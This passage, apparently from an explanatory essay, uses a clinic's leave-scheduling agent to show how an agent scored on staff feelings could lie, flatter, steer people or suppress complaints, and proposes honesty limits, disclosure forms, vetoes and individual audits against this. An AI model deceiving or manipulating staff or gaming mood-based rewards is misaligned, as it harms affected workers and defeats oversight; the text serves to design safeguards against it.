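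Full-information forecasts are also hard to check, because the clinic can ask Dana how she feels, but she rarely knows everything. After each decision, the clinic could tell a sample of staff the whole story and then ask how they feel. This would also discourage managers from making decisions they would not want to explain.

With fixed beliefs, neither lying nor lowering expectations improves the score. But lying scores the same as cancelling honestly, so the agent has no reason to prefer the truth. It also gets no credit for telling Dana something useful and true, such as that a colleague can take over at four o'clock. Williams and colleagues doubt that any method proposed so far is enough to prevent harm without unrealistic assumptions. Here, the clinic would have to assume that it can separate the effects that occur through Dana's beliefs from all others.

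### Honesty rules, vetoes and audits

The clinic can instead make honesty a fixed limit, so that the agent may never send a message it has reason to think false or misleading, whatever the score. This rules out the lie even if the clinic has chosen a bad weight or the forecasts are wrong. Banning only false statements is not enough, because the model in the booking experiment turned to steering people when lying no longer helped it. The clinic should therefore also require disclosure. It could send every cancellation on a standard form that states who made the decision, why, what alternatives the clinic tried and how to appeal. A manager can check the form against the agent's records, and the form leaves little room for flattery.

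Another safeguard is to let predictions only veto an action or prompt a question, so that the agent gets no reward for making someone feel better. But the agent would still choose the lie, because it passes a limit based on the ordinary forecast and has a higher task value. The veto needs a forecast that the agent can't lower by choosing its words, such as one based on full information or fixed beliefs. A low forecast should never count as permission. Cancelling approved leave would need Dana's agreement or a manager's decision even if the agent predicted that she wouldn't mind. The clinic should write the question that the agent asks her, because "You wouldn't mind helping us out, would you?" is hard to refuse.

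The clinic still needs staff to report how they feel so that it can correct the agent's forecasts, but it should not use those reports to reward the agent. An agent rewarded for good moods learns to prevent angry answers by any means that work, even though those answers show where its forecasts were wrong. The clinic creates the same incentive if it tries several versions of the agent and keeps the one whose staff report the best moods.

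Finally, someone should audit what happens to people separately from how they feel. At the clinic, this means checking each nurse's lost leave, notice and appeals, and comparing the agent's messages with its records. The audit has to look at individuals because averages would hide an agent that misled only a few of them. If it misled 2% of staff, a random check of 20 people's messages would have a 67% chance of missing them all. An auditor would need to check 149 people to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

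The auditor can look for manipulation more efficiently by checking where the agent would gain most from it, such as among nurses who have lost a lot of leave and never complained, or who rely on the agent most. The auditor can also give the agent pairs of invented nurses who are identical except that one seems trusting and the other checks everything. If the trusting nurse gets a different explanation for the same cancellation, the clinic should stop the agent from writing to staff until the clinic knows why.
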